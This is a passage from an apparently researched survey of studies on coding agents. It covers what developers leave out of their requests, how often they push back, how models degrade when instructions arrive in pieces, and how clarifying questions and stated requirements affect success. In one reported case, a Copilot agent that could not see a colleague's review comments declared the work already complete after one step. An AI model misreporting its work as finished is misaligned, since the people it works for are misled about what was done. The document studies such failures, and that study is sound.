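Tang and colleagues left out command-line agents, such as Claude Code, because people give them larger tasks and direct them less from turn to turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers those agents. Its sessions come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the code the developer saved. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions and 63,000 prompts, or ten to eleven prompts per session on average. By September the collection had more than tripled and covered 707 repositories.

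A language model labelled the main intent of each prompt from its text alone. In the first release, 19% of prompts asked for an explanation of existing code, 13% asked for new code, 13% concerned version control (saving and combining changes), and 13% asked for help with a fault. The model put 27% under "other", sometimes because the prompt made no sense without the conversation around it.

A second model classified each prompt, given the conversation that preceded it, as pushback if it corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. In the April release, users pushed back in 39% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 5%. In September, counting only Claude Code sessions, they did one or the other on 50% of prompts. The rates stayed fairly steady from January to September, so the higher figure probably reflects a different mix of sessions rather than worse agents. Claude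 Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

These rates are only estimates. Two researchers agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94% of test cases, but the model that labelled the full collection matched their agreed labels in only 79 of 100. If that error rate holds throughout, the true pushback rate for September, reported as 46%, could be as low as 25% if every error was a false alarm, or as high as 67% if every error was a missed case. The true rate is presumably well inside that range.

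Pushback also has several causes, and only some of it supplies a requirement that the user had in mind but left out. One user asked an agent to update a README file, a project's introductory page. The agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted and resent the request word for word. Another user pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked. A third wanted to hide a command at first and later wanted to remove it entirely.

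Pushback was especially common, at 74%, in work on the visible parts of programs. That fits the earlier finding that customers discover some requirements only when they see a result. Users also often interrupted when an agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out. That step was the last action in 15% of interrupted turns, though it makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. A written plan apparently lets people spot a misunderstanding before the agent changes any code.

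Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent pursues it. "Mind changers", who alter the goal itself, made up at most 10% of sessions in the first release. This suggests that many users have standards they don't state until the agent fails to meet them. But the researchers instructed the model that classified the sessions to choose "expert nitpicker" over "other" in some doubtful cases, and its labels matched theirs only 69% of the time.

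### Whose sessions become public

Both collections cover only developers who chose to install a recording tool and then published the recordings. In Tang's data, 67% of repositories had a single contributor, and the typical project had 15 saved changes over four active days. Someone building a small program alone has few team conventions, existing customers or legal limits to mention, so employees may leave out more than these logs show. Developers who know strangers can read their prompts may also write more carefully than usual.

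About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of Entire itself, whose developers are not typical users of coding agents. The collection also leaves out sessions in which the developer gave up and saved nothing, so the worst misunderstandings are probably missing. Tang and colleagues expect less of this filtering in their data because SpecStory exports chats automatically, and their logs contain many unresolved failures.

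Companies hold far more representative records, but outsiders can seldom examine them. Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through a tool that showed them only summary categories. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that leans towards casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Anthropic's data. The coding logs have a different bias, but results from them could also fail to hold for more representative records.

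### Details a developer may mean to add later

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) tested how agents handle requests written the way developers write them in chat. SWE-Bench is a set of programming tasks in which an agent repairs faults described in real bug reports. Garg and colleagues studied records of how developers write to a chat-based coding agent, then rewrote the formal reports in that style. They concluded that testing with the original reports had overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% on public benchmarks and by about 10 to 16% on a private one. Models may have seen the public bug reports during training, so part of the larger gap on public benchmarks could come from losing familiar wording rather than information.

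Counting what is missing from a developer's first message treats every omission as a failure, but in a real session the developer can send a second message and may intend to supply the rest once it matters. Tang and colleagues describe very short messages as low-effort probes, where the developer adds detail only if the assistant fails without it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs described speakers doing much the same.

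The first message of a session often continues an earlier task. In Tang's data, developers tended to carry on with the same kind of work after opening a new chat, apparently to clear a history that had grown too long. One told the assistant to write a prompt for the next chat. Developers also leave some information out of their typed messages because it is in a context file, a standing instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. According to *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of such files for Cursor, developers use them for facts about the project, coding conventions, general guidelines and examples. SpecStory's exports also often omit images that a developer attached.

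Requests to Copilot's cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers instead of in the developer's editor, depend even more on surrounding material. *AgentLogs* (2026) reports that people started 42% of sessions from a comment or review on a proposed code change, and 18% by assigning the agent an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and feature requests. They typed a separate prompt for only about 19%. A comment like "fix this too" may be clear to anyone who can see the page it is on.

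The developer can still be wrong about what the agent sees. In a case from *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), a developer asked Copilot to deal with a colleague's review comments. Copilot could not see the comments because the colleague had not tagged it in them, and after one step it reported that the work was already complete. The developer had left the comments out of the request because Copilot seemed to have them already. Planning to add detail later would not have helped, since the developer did not know anything was missing.

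Working in steps can also prompt people to clarify what they want, a benefit that counting omissions doesn't capture. Stanford's SALT Lab, one of the outside groups in Anthropic's project, found that difficulties in working with Claude often had this effect.

### The cost of giving instructions in pieces

Adding details later works only if the model uses them as well as it would have at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with 15 models and 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. They split each instruction into pieces, which a second model, playing the user, gave over several messages. In one instruction, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The second model first asked only how long the boy needed to get ready, then added one fact per message.

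As a check, they also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. If cutting up the instruction had lost information, the list would have caused trouble too. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, show the pattern:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Write a database query | 93% | 87% | 46% |
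| Call the right software functions | 95% | 99% | 63% |
| Solve a word problem in arithmetic | 92% | 90% | 71% |

Across all models and six tasks, performance was 5% lower than the original with the list and 39% lower with the piecemeal version. Most of the piecemeal loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse than with the original, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

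Laban and colleagues traced the problem partly to models answering too soon. A model with only some of the facts assumes the rest, proposes a full solution, and then builds on that solution when the real facts arrive. For example, an agent might make the order program return an empty list when the file is empty. If it then learns that an empty file means the export failed, it might add a warning but still return the empty list.

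The problem occurred even with smaller omissions. When the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, two models became unreliable with only two pieces. Repeating all the pieces at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59% to 77%. It scored 91% when it got them as a list in a new conversation, so its earlier attempts seem to have kept misleading it even after it had all the facts. That supports the advice to start a new chat with a summary of the requirements when a session goes wrong.

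The experiment differs from real coding in ways that could exaggerate the loss. Developers constantly inspect answers and say what is wrong with them, but the simulated user only released facts. The models also had no project to read and no tests to run. Other differences could understate the loss. As the researchers point out, the simulated user never changed direction and had always supplied all the necessary facts by the end of the conversation.

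Laban and colleagues always put the general goal first, and their simulated user then chose whichever remaining piece fitted the conversation best. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the problem when it objects that they shuffled the pieces and could have made a conversation incoherent, for example by changing a quantity before introducing it.

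Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, which are the closest to what coding agents do. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) still measured losses of up to 65%, but substantially reduced them by training models to keep a short running summary of what the user had said. It therefore appears that model developers can train away at least part of this weakness.

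Until corrections work reliably, developers have more reason to state details in the first message. In the earlier example of a quick chat, stating a detail took 15 seconds and leaving it out added 9 on average, so the developer did better to wait. If only half of all corrections work, the developer needs two on average. Leaving the detail out then adds 18 seconds, so stating it in the first message is faster. Waiting still makes sense for details the developer has not yet decided.

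### Whether experience changes what people state

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, which were not drawn from opt-in public logs. No researcher read the transcripts. Instead, a model listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it, so they usually left the method to the agent.

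The model also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which bookkeeping rules a Python script must enforce. The differences between the two ends of the scale were large:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per prompt | about 5 | about 12 |
| Words of agent output per prompt | about 600 | about 3,200 |
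| Verified success when a session hit trouble | 4% | 15% |
| Abandoned when a session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

In the unadjusted figures, experts get 140% more actions per prompt than novices, but much of that difference seems to come from other things that vary between the two groups. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions per prompt for each step up the five-point scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

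Success rose with expertise mostly at the lower levels. Novices reached verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for people at intermediate level and above. Occupation mattered much less. The rate was 30% for people in software jobs and 26% for others. Knowing the problem well seems to help more than knowing how to program, perhaps because people can state only the requirements they know about.

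However, these figures cannot show that expertise makes people write more precise requests, because precision was one of the three signs the model used to classify users as experts. Another was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. If a session goes badly because of a confused request, the model will therefore tend to classify the user as a novice, whatever they know. A fairer test would rate people's knowledge before the session and then compare what they typed.

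Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that long-standing Claude users were more likely to get successful responses, and attributes this partly to habits and strategies they had developed. Earlier Anthropic data on Claude Code, reported by The Decoder, show one such habit. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and interrupting, which would make it less important to get the first message right. None of these studies compared the same people's early and late requests, so it is still unknown whether their first messages also became more complete.

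## Which missing information makes coding agents fail

Session logs show what developers leave out, but not which omissions matter, because every developer was working on a different task. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only the request. Kim and colleagues did this in *RealSWE*, after counting what real requests contain.

### What 718 opening requests contained

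The study took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions in the SWE-chat collection and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or help with a fault. It then discarded 871 of these, mostly because the developer had not written them. A language model had written 542, nearly all of them Claude Code plans, and other tools had inserted or wrapped 273 more. That left 427 bug-fix requests and 291 feature requests.

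GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each request into categories that follow GitHub's standard templates. It did the same for 1,229 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test sets.

| Type of request | Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark tasks that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem statement: the failure, with any error message | 99.8% | 100% |
| Bug fix | Desired behaviour: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
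| Bug fix | Steps to reproduce the failure | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix | Environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix | Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature | Problem statement: the feature wanted | 99.7% | 100% |
| Feature | Motivation: why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature | Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 88% contained little or nothing beyond a problem statement, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. 64% of the real requests contained only the problem statement.

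These figures cover only requests that people typed themselves. Kim and colleagues removed 523 cases in which a developer opened a session with a plan drafted by Claude Code. Such plans give the agent far more detail than typed requests do. Some developers also leave out the desired behaviour because it is obvious, as in "The save button does nothing."

As in the session logs, sparse requests were sometimes long. They averaged 1,427 characters, presumably because people pasted in error messages. The average for the shortest benchmark in the comparison was not much higher, at 1,672.

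### Removing one kind of information at a time

Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on 381 benchmark tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 features) whose descriptions covered every category. GPT-5.4 had sorted the sentences by category without rewriting them, so the researchers could remove one category and leave the rest intact. GPT-5.4 then rephrased each version in the casual, imperative style of real requests. All versions of a task form a "family" with the same tests. The resolution rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's change passes those tests.

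The first experiment compared the original descriptions with versions that included only what real requests usually contain. All seven models did worse on the reduced versions, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.1% to 36.7%. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on features. Six of the seven models also cost more to run, by 6% on average, so they seem to have searched a little more without making up for the missing information.

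The second experiment removed the categories one after another, using four of the models. These are the average results for bug fixes:

| What the request contained | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Everything in the original, in casual style | 56% |
| The same without additional information | 54% |
| Also without the environment | 55% |
| Also without the reproduction steps | 54% |
| Also without the desired behaviour, leaving only the problem statement | 46% |

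Removing the desired behaviour lowered every model's score by 7.1 to 8.9 points, while removing the other three categories lowered scores by 1.8 points altogether. One model scored higher without the environment details.

The desired behaviour was removed last, when little else was left to make up for it, so the order of removal might have exaggerated its effect. Kim and colleagues therefore tested two of the models with and without the desired behaviour in five different combinations of the other categories. Including it added between 6.4 and 10.4 points in every comparison, and seven of the ten differences were still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

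Removing the motivation from feature requests had a smaller and less uniform effect. It lowered performance by 3.4 points on average, but one model dropped 7.1 points and the other three dropped 1.8 to 2.8, which could be chance. Even the average is doubtful, since one of the two statistical checks barely distinguishes it from zero and the other does not rule out chance (p = 0.076). Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation adds less because a feature request already describes what the program should do.

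Tone made no consistent difference, so developers don't need to write a polished report. Rephrasing a formal report casually, without removing any information, changed the average by 0.0 points for bug fixes and −1.8 for features, and none of the individual changes was significant.

### Why the desired behaviour matters more than length

An agent can run the program to reproduce a failure and check which versions are installed. But the code only shows the current behavior the developer is complaining about, not what they want the program to do instead.

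One of the test requests reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning. It doesn't specify whether the glossary should keep both spellings as separate entries or treat them as one, so an agent that reproduces the warning still has to choose. Similarly, a developer whose program crashes on an empty order file could add the software version and a script that triggers the crash. The request would be several times longer but would still fit all three repairs. The six words "It should stop with an error" would rule out the empty list.

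The results fit this explanation. All four models scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when the problem statement came with the desired behaviour than when it came with additional information. But Kim and colleagues did not compare texts of equal length, so length may explain some of the difference.

The eight-point gain is modest but worthwhile. Agents fixed 46% of the bugs from the problem statement alone, and for most bugs, adding the desired behaviour did not change the outcome. Still, if a failed attempt takes ten minutes to repair, reducing the chance of failure by 8 points saves 48 seconds on average, while typing a sentence to describe the desired behaviour takes perhaps 15 seconds.

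The gain for an ordinary user may be smaller because of how the researchers built the tasks. Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements that specifies the behaviour its tests will check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before sorting it. At least 45% of the 381 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. For the bug fixes among them, the "desired behaviour" is probably closer to a tester's specification than to a sentence a developer would type. In feature requests, much of the same list would count as part of the problem statement, which no version removed. That may be another reason why features lost less.

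The finding that environment details didn't help also has limits. For roughly half of the bug fixes, the original report gave no such details, and the researchers added them from the machine that ran the tests. The people who wrote those reports presumably saw no need for the details, so it is not surprising that adding them didn't help. They could still help with a bug that appears only on one operating system.

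The seven models did not include the strongest ones of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The agents had a single attempt and could not ask questions or receive corrections. A model rephrased the requests, and quality checks found no serious changes of content. However, the rephrased requests still contain file names and error output that someone chose for a public bug report, and a developer's own request may describe the problem much more vaguely.

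### Error messages and what users can supply

Every version of the *RealSWE* requests kept the error messages, so the experiment does not show how much they matter. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed error messages as well as other details. They first identified six kinds of missing information from experts' notes on 112 badly underspecified SWE-bench issues. GPT-5 then rewrote complete issues to leave out one to three of these kinds, and an agent running the open model Seed OSS 36B attempted 700 of the rewritten issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

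The researchers used Shapley values to divide the loss among the six kinds of information. An item's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the items could be added. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 40% with only the error message, 25% with only the expected behaviour, and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its value is 22.5. The expected behaviour adds 5 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to the full gain of 30 points.

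The researchers applied this method to statistical models that predicted success from the information each issue contained. The table compares the results with the questions that GPT-5 asked when it could request missing information:

| Kind of information | Share of total importance | Share of GPT-5's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | 34.0% | 10.2% |
| Implementation details | 18.4% | 16.4% |
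| Version and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Reproduction steps | 14.3% | 30.2% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| External references | 6.5% | 2.2% |

Expected behaviour comes fifth here, although in *RealSWE* it was the most valuable addition to a bug report. This ranking is rough because the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 was also told to keep a vague mention of the expected behaviour, or of the error, if the issue would otherwise sound unnatural. *RealSWE* is better evidence on this point because it compared the same tasks with and without the desired behaviour, on four models rather than one.

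*Asking What Matters* also concludes that people most often omit information of only moderate value, but its text and table disagree on the figures behind this conclusion. In the text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the 112 issues and error information from 33%, while the table reverses the two figures. If the table is correct, error information was both the most commonly missing and the most important.

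A question is useful only if the user can answer it. The researchers called a question answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened version did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could copy, observe or run, such as "Which Python version?" or "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls that led to a crash). Unanswerable questions asked about a program's inner workings or for a judgment, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable by this measure, though real users may know things they didn't put in the issue.

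Judging by these examples, most users could supply an error message, a version number or a short script that triggers the fault. Implementation details are harder to supply, since someone who reports a bug may never have seen the code. Often only the user knows the expected behaviour, if they have decided what it should be.

The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were important, answerable, specific to the issue and not already answered in it. On 250 issues, the agent's success rate was 22.4% without questions, 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked 3.0. The agent succeeded on only three more issues with CLARITI than with GPT-5, so the main benefit was that CLARITI took less of the user's time. When the researchers trained CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was only 24.4%, so poor questions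 apparently barely helped the agent.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask about missing information and what they gain by asking. GPT-4o summarized 500 SWE-bench Verified issues so vaguely that an agent should not be able to solve them. Agents received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full issue.

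When agents had to ask questions, their success rates improved by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issue. Older Claude models reached up to 80% of theirs, and the open models Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 reached only 59% and 54%.

In a second experiment, each agent received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The instructions ranged from a neutral invitation to ask about anything unclear to a strong warning that success depended on having every detail.

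| Model | Instruction | Summaries it did not ask about | Full issues it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

The models almost never asked clarifying questions without such an instruction, which fits the finding that Claude Code asked one in only about 3% of turns. A strong instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but mostly made Llama ask about everything. Gaps in real requests are probably harder to notice, because the summaries were much vaguer than most bug reports. The simulated user may also have been more patient than a real one.

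Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the project first and then asked about four questions, while Qwen 3 Coder asked about six right away, including some it could have answered from the code. Stronger models have less need to ask where things are. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 38% of issues when it did not ask which files to change and 60% when it did, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 61% and 67%. The models chose when to ask, so the issues they asked about may have differed from the others, but the pattern suggests that better agents can save their questions for what the user wants.

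### Results from newer models

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. For each task, the agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client until it chose to stop, and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed every test on 67 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60.

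Only two cheaper models also attempted the tasks without questions and with complete requirements. Their results, like those from *Asking What Matters*, show how much of the loss the questions recovered:

(rate with questions − rate without) / (rate with full information − rate without)

| Who asked the questions | Without questions | With questions | With full information | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
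| GPT-5, in *Asking What Matters* | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
| CLARITI, in *Asking What Matters* | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, in *SWE-Clar* | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, in *SWE-Clar* | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

CLARITI recovered 88% of full performance, but the share of the loss recovered is a stricter measure. Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss in every case, but never all of it.

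The rates of 5% and 6% are so low partly because the opening requests could leave out details the tests depend on, such as how to start the program and what its output should look like. An agent that guessed these details sensibly would still fail. The agents also had instructions to ask about such details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked on their own.

Agents still incorrectly described 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially missing requirements that the client later explained in full, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna also failed a quarter of the tasks with complete requirements, and a better request could not have prevented those failures.

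In the real conversations behind these jobs, clients revealed an average of 69% of the requirements missing from their first request in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so questions at the start would probably have missed some of them.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write code from incomplete descriptions of research ideas. When the researchers supplied the missing detail, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 45% to 85%. A capable model can thus use such detail well when it is provided, but in ordinary work someone first has to notice that it is missing.

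### Missing constraints

Tests that check only whether the software works miss some failures. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues separately measured whether agents finished a task and whether they kept to its constraints, such as a ban on reading protected files. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks, many of them command-line jobs such as setting directory permissions.

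| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.6% of the runs where the request lacked a goal would have succeeded if the agents had received answers. The estimate for missing constraints is only 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about them. How often agents asked also depended on the software that connected the model to its tools. They asked in 27% of the underspecified runs with one program and in 9 to 11% with the other three.

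The zero in the last row is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers deliberately gave agents tools that broke the constraints, and an agent is unlikely to follow a constraint it hasn't been given. The same can happen with a real request, and it is difficult to spot afterwards. Agents that aren't told the goal usually leave the work visibly unfinished, but agents that aren't told the constraints finish as often as usual, so the user has little reason to look for a problem. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use.

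## Leaving requirements out of a prompt versus writing them all in

If agents quietly break constraints that nobody gave them, one remedy is to write every requirement down. Developers who build a product on a language model can do this in the standing prompt that accompanies each user's message, and those who work with a coding agent can do it in a context file. Both are written once and used many times, so developers have more reason to be thorough than someone typing a single request.

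### Sixty requirements, half of them left out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied standing prompts in *What Prompts Don't Say*. In the prompt for one of their tasks, a travel adviser, the developer asks for personal recommendations in a friendly tone, tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences and forbids it to handle bookings. A user writes "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July". The model can follow every line of the prompt and still not mention that the user may need a visa, or that the July weather could spoil some of the activities.

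To measure how models deal with such gaps, the researchers first listed what a developer might plausibly want in three tasks: travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. For each task, they collected candidate requirements from published prompts, GPT-4o's ideas about what could go wrong, and its criticism of weaker models' replies. Three people who knew the task marked the candidates they thought important. The final list had 20 requirements per task, each marked by at least one of the three.

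The researchers gave each requirement an automatic check, either a short Python program or a language model following a written plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with about 96% of them. The researchers then wrote 20 prompts per task. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and every requirement appeared in exactly half of the prompts.

### What models guessed

Three models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt left it out. The effect varied enormously. In the worst case the drop was 93.1 points, but in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time anyway. How often models guessed this well depended on the kind of requirement:

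| Kind of requirement | Cases in which the model guessed it |
|---|---|
| Concerns the format of the reply | 70.7% |
| Came from an existing prompt | 65.2% |
| Applies to every reply | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some user messages | 22.9% |
| Came from examining faulty replies | 21.5% |

Developers had apparently used many of their words to ask for things the models would have done anyway. Conditional requirements, such as mentioning visas, most needed to be written down, but they made up only 14% of the requirements from existing prompts.

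Even the 22.9% is inflated, because the check counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. If one user in five planned a trip abroad, a travel adviser that never mentioned visas would still score 80% on the requirement to mention them.

The models' guesses also changed between versions. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. For 5.9% of unstated requirements, the rate at which the model met them fell by more than 20 percentage points when one version replaced another. Drops that large were almost twice as common as for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. The comparison probably understates the risk to a developer who relies on the model guessing correctly, because a requirement met only 10% of the time cannot fall by 20 points, and more of the unstated requirements start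 out that low.

### What happened when the prompt stated everything

When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, missing about three per reply, and Llama 3.3 met each one 79.7% of the time.

About 11% of requirement pairs conflicted. For example, an explanation that a beginner can follow is harder to write if it must also describe error handling and software libraries. Compliance with some other requirements fell even without an obvious conflict, such as an 81.3-point drop in GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples.

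Yang and colleagues call stating everything an anti-pattern, but their own figures support a milder verdict. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones. A prompt that states ten of 20 requirements should therefore satisfy about

(10 × 83.6% + 10 × 59.5%) / 20 ≈ 72%

of the whole list. With 19 stated, the rate for each stated requirement fell to 78.5%, but the total comes to

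(19 × 78.5% + 1 × 59.5%) / 20 ≈ 78%

This rough estimate combines averages from separate experiments and assumes that models guess unstated requirements equally well whatever the prompt's length. It suggests that stating nearly every requirement is better than leaving out half at random, even though each instruction gets less attention. A long prompt is a poor choice only if the developer can pick a better subset than a random one.

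### Why missing requirements are hard to find

Before picking a subset, a developer has to know what the requirements are. The usual practice is to try a prompt on a few messages and add a line when a reply goes wrong. That reveals a gap only if the message makes the requirement relevant, the model violates it and the developer notices. Let p be the product of those three probabilities. To have a 95% chance of finding the gap, the developer has to read

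N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p)

replies, which is the earlier formula for trial runs in crowd work, solved for the number of trials. The first row below uses Yang and colleagues' figures for a conditional requirement, applied here to visas, and the other two are invented.

| Unstated requirement | Relevant | Violated when relevant | Noticed | Replies to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention visas | 20% | 50% | 100% | 29 |
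| Warn about the weather | 50% | 20% | 50% | 59 |
| Suggest nothing dangerous | 100% | 1% | 100% | 299 |

The developer would have to repeat this reading after every change of model or prompt. Noticing what is missing may be the hardest part, since someone who has never needed a visa can read an itinerary that doesn't mention visas and not see the omission.

Running the same request several times and looking for disagreement takes little effort, but it often fails to reveal missing requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on short programming tasks with details missing. For 50 to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs that a model wrote for the task behaved identically. These programs all followed one reading of the request, so comparing them did not show that it allowed others.

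A list made for the type of task is more promising. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a method for finding what users should include for a given kind of task. Following the resulting guidelines improved performance by 15 to 82% on average across the benchmarks. When a model used them to decide what to ask, the share of incomplete programming tasks it solved was also 33 percentage points higher.

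### How the method chooses what to write

Yang and colleagues' selection method assumes the full list of requirements is known. It gives each requirement a variable, r₁ to rₙ, which is 1 if the prompt states the requirement and 0 if it does not. It searches for the combination that maximizes f(r), the average rate at which replies meet all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out.

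Including or omitting each of 19 requirements gives 524,288 possible combinations, and the researchers could test only nine. They used Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to pick a promising combination to try next. For the travel adviser, one trial might drop the line about enthusiasm and keep the one about visas. If the replies stay enthusiastic, the score doesn't drop, and there are fewer instructions to interfere with one another.

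The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.3 with 19 requirements in the prompt. They also tried a second method that rewrites the prompt using the whole list of requirements and feedback from the automatic checks.

| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 requirements, as a list | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Selected subset | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
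| Rewritten with feedback | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |

Selection shortened the prompts by 41 to 45%, but it improved quality by less than a point for the travel adviser. Rewriting worked better on code explanations. It grouped related requirements and put them in a logical order, so long lists may cause problems partly because they are badly organized.

A test with a coding agent gave a similar result. The researchers took a website-building prompt with 25 rules from a community of Cursor users. The agent's code followed 44% of the rules when the prompt stated them all, and 47% when a 72% shorter prompt stated only selected rules.

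The score f(r) counts every requirement equally, so a missing visa warning lowers it no more than a lack of enthusiasm does. A requirement that seldom applies also barely affects the average. A developer who used the method unchanged could therefore drop the visa requirement, and a customer could be turned away at the border. The method also needs a reliable check for every requirement, and the experiments together took over 1.5 million model calls. That may be worthwhile for a prompt that serves thousands of customers, but it hardly is for a single task request.

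### Which results hold for models of 2026

Yang and colleagues later confirmed their main findings on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also now out of date. Newer models have been tested most thoroughly on prompts with too many instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints on a short text, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, first fell below a 50% chance of meeting every constraint when it was given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% with three or fewer.

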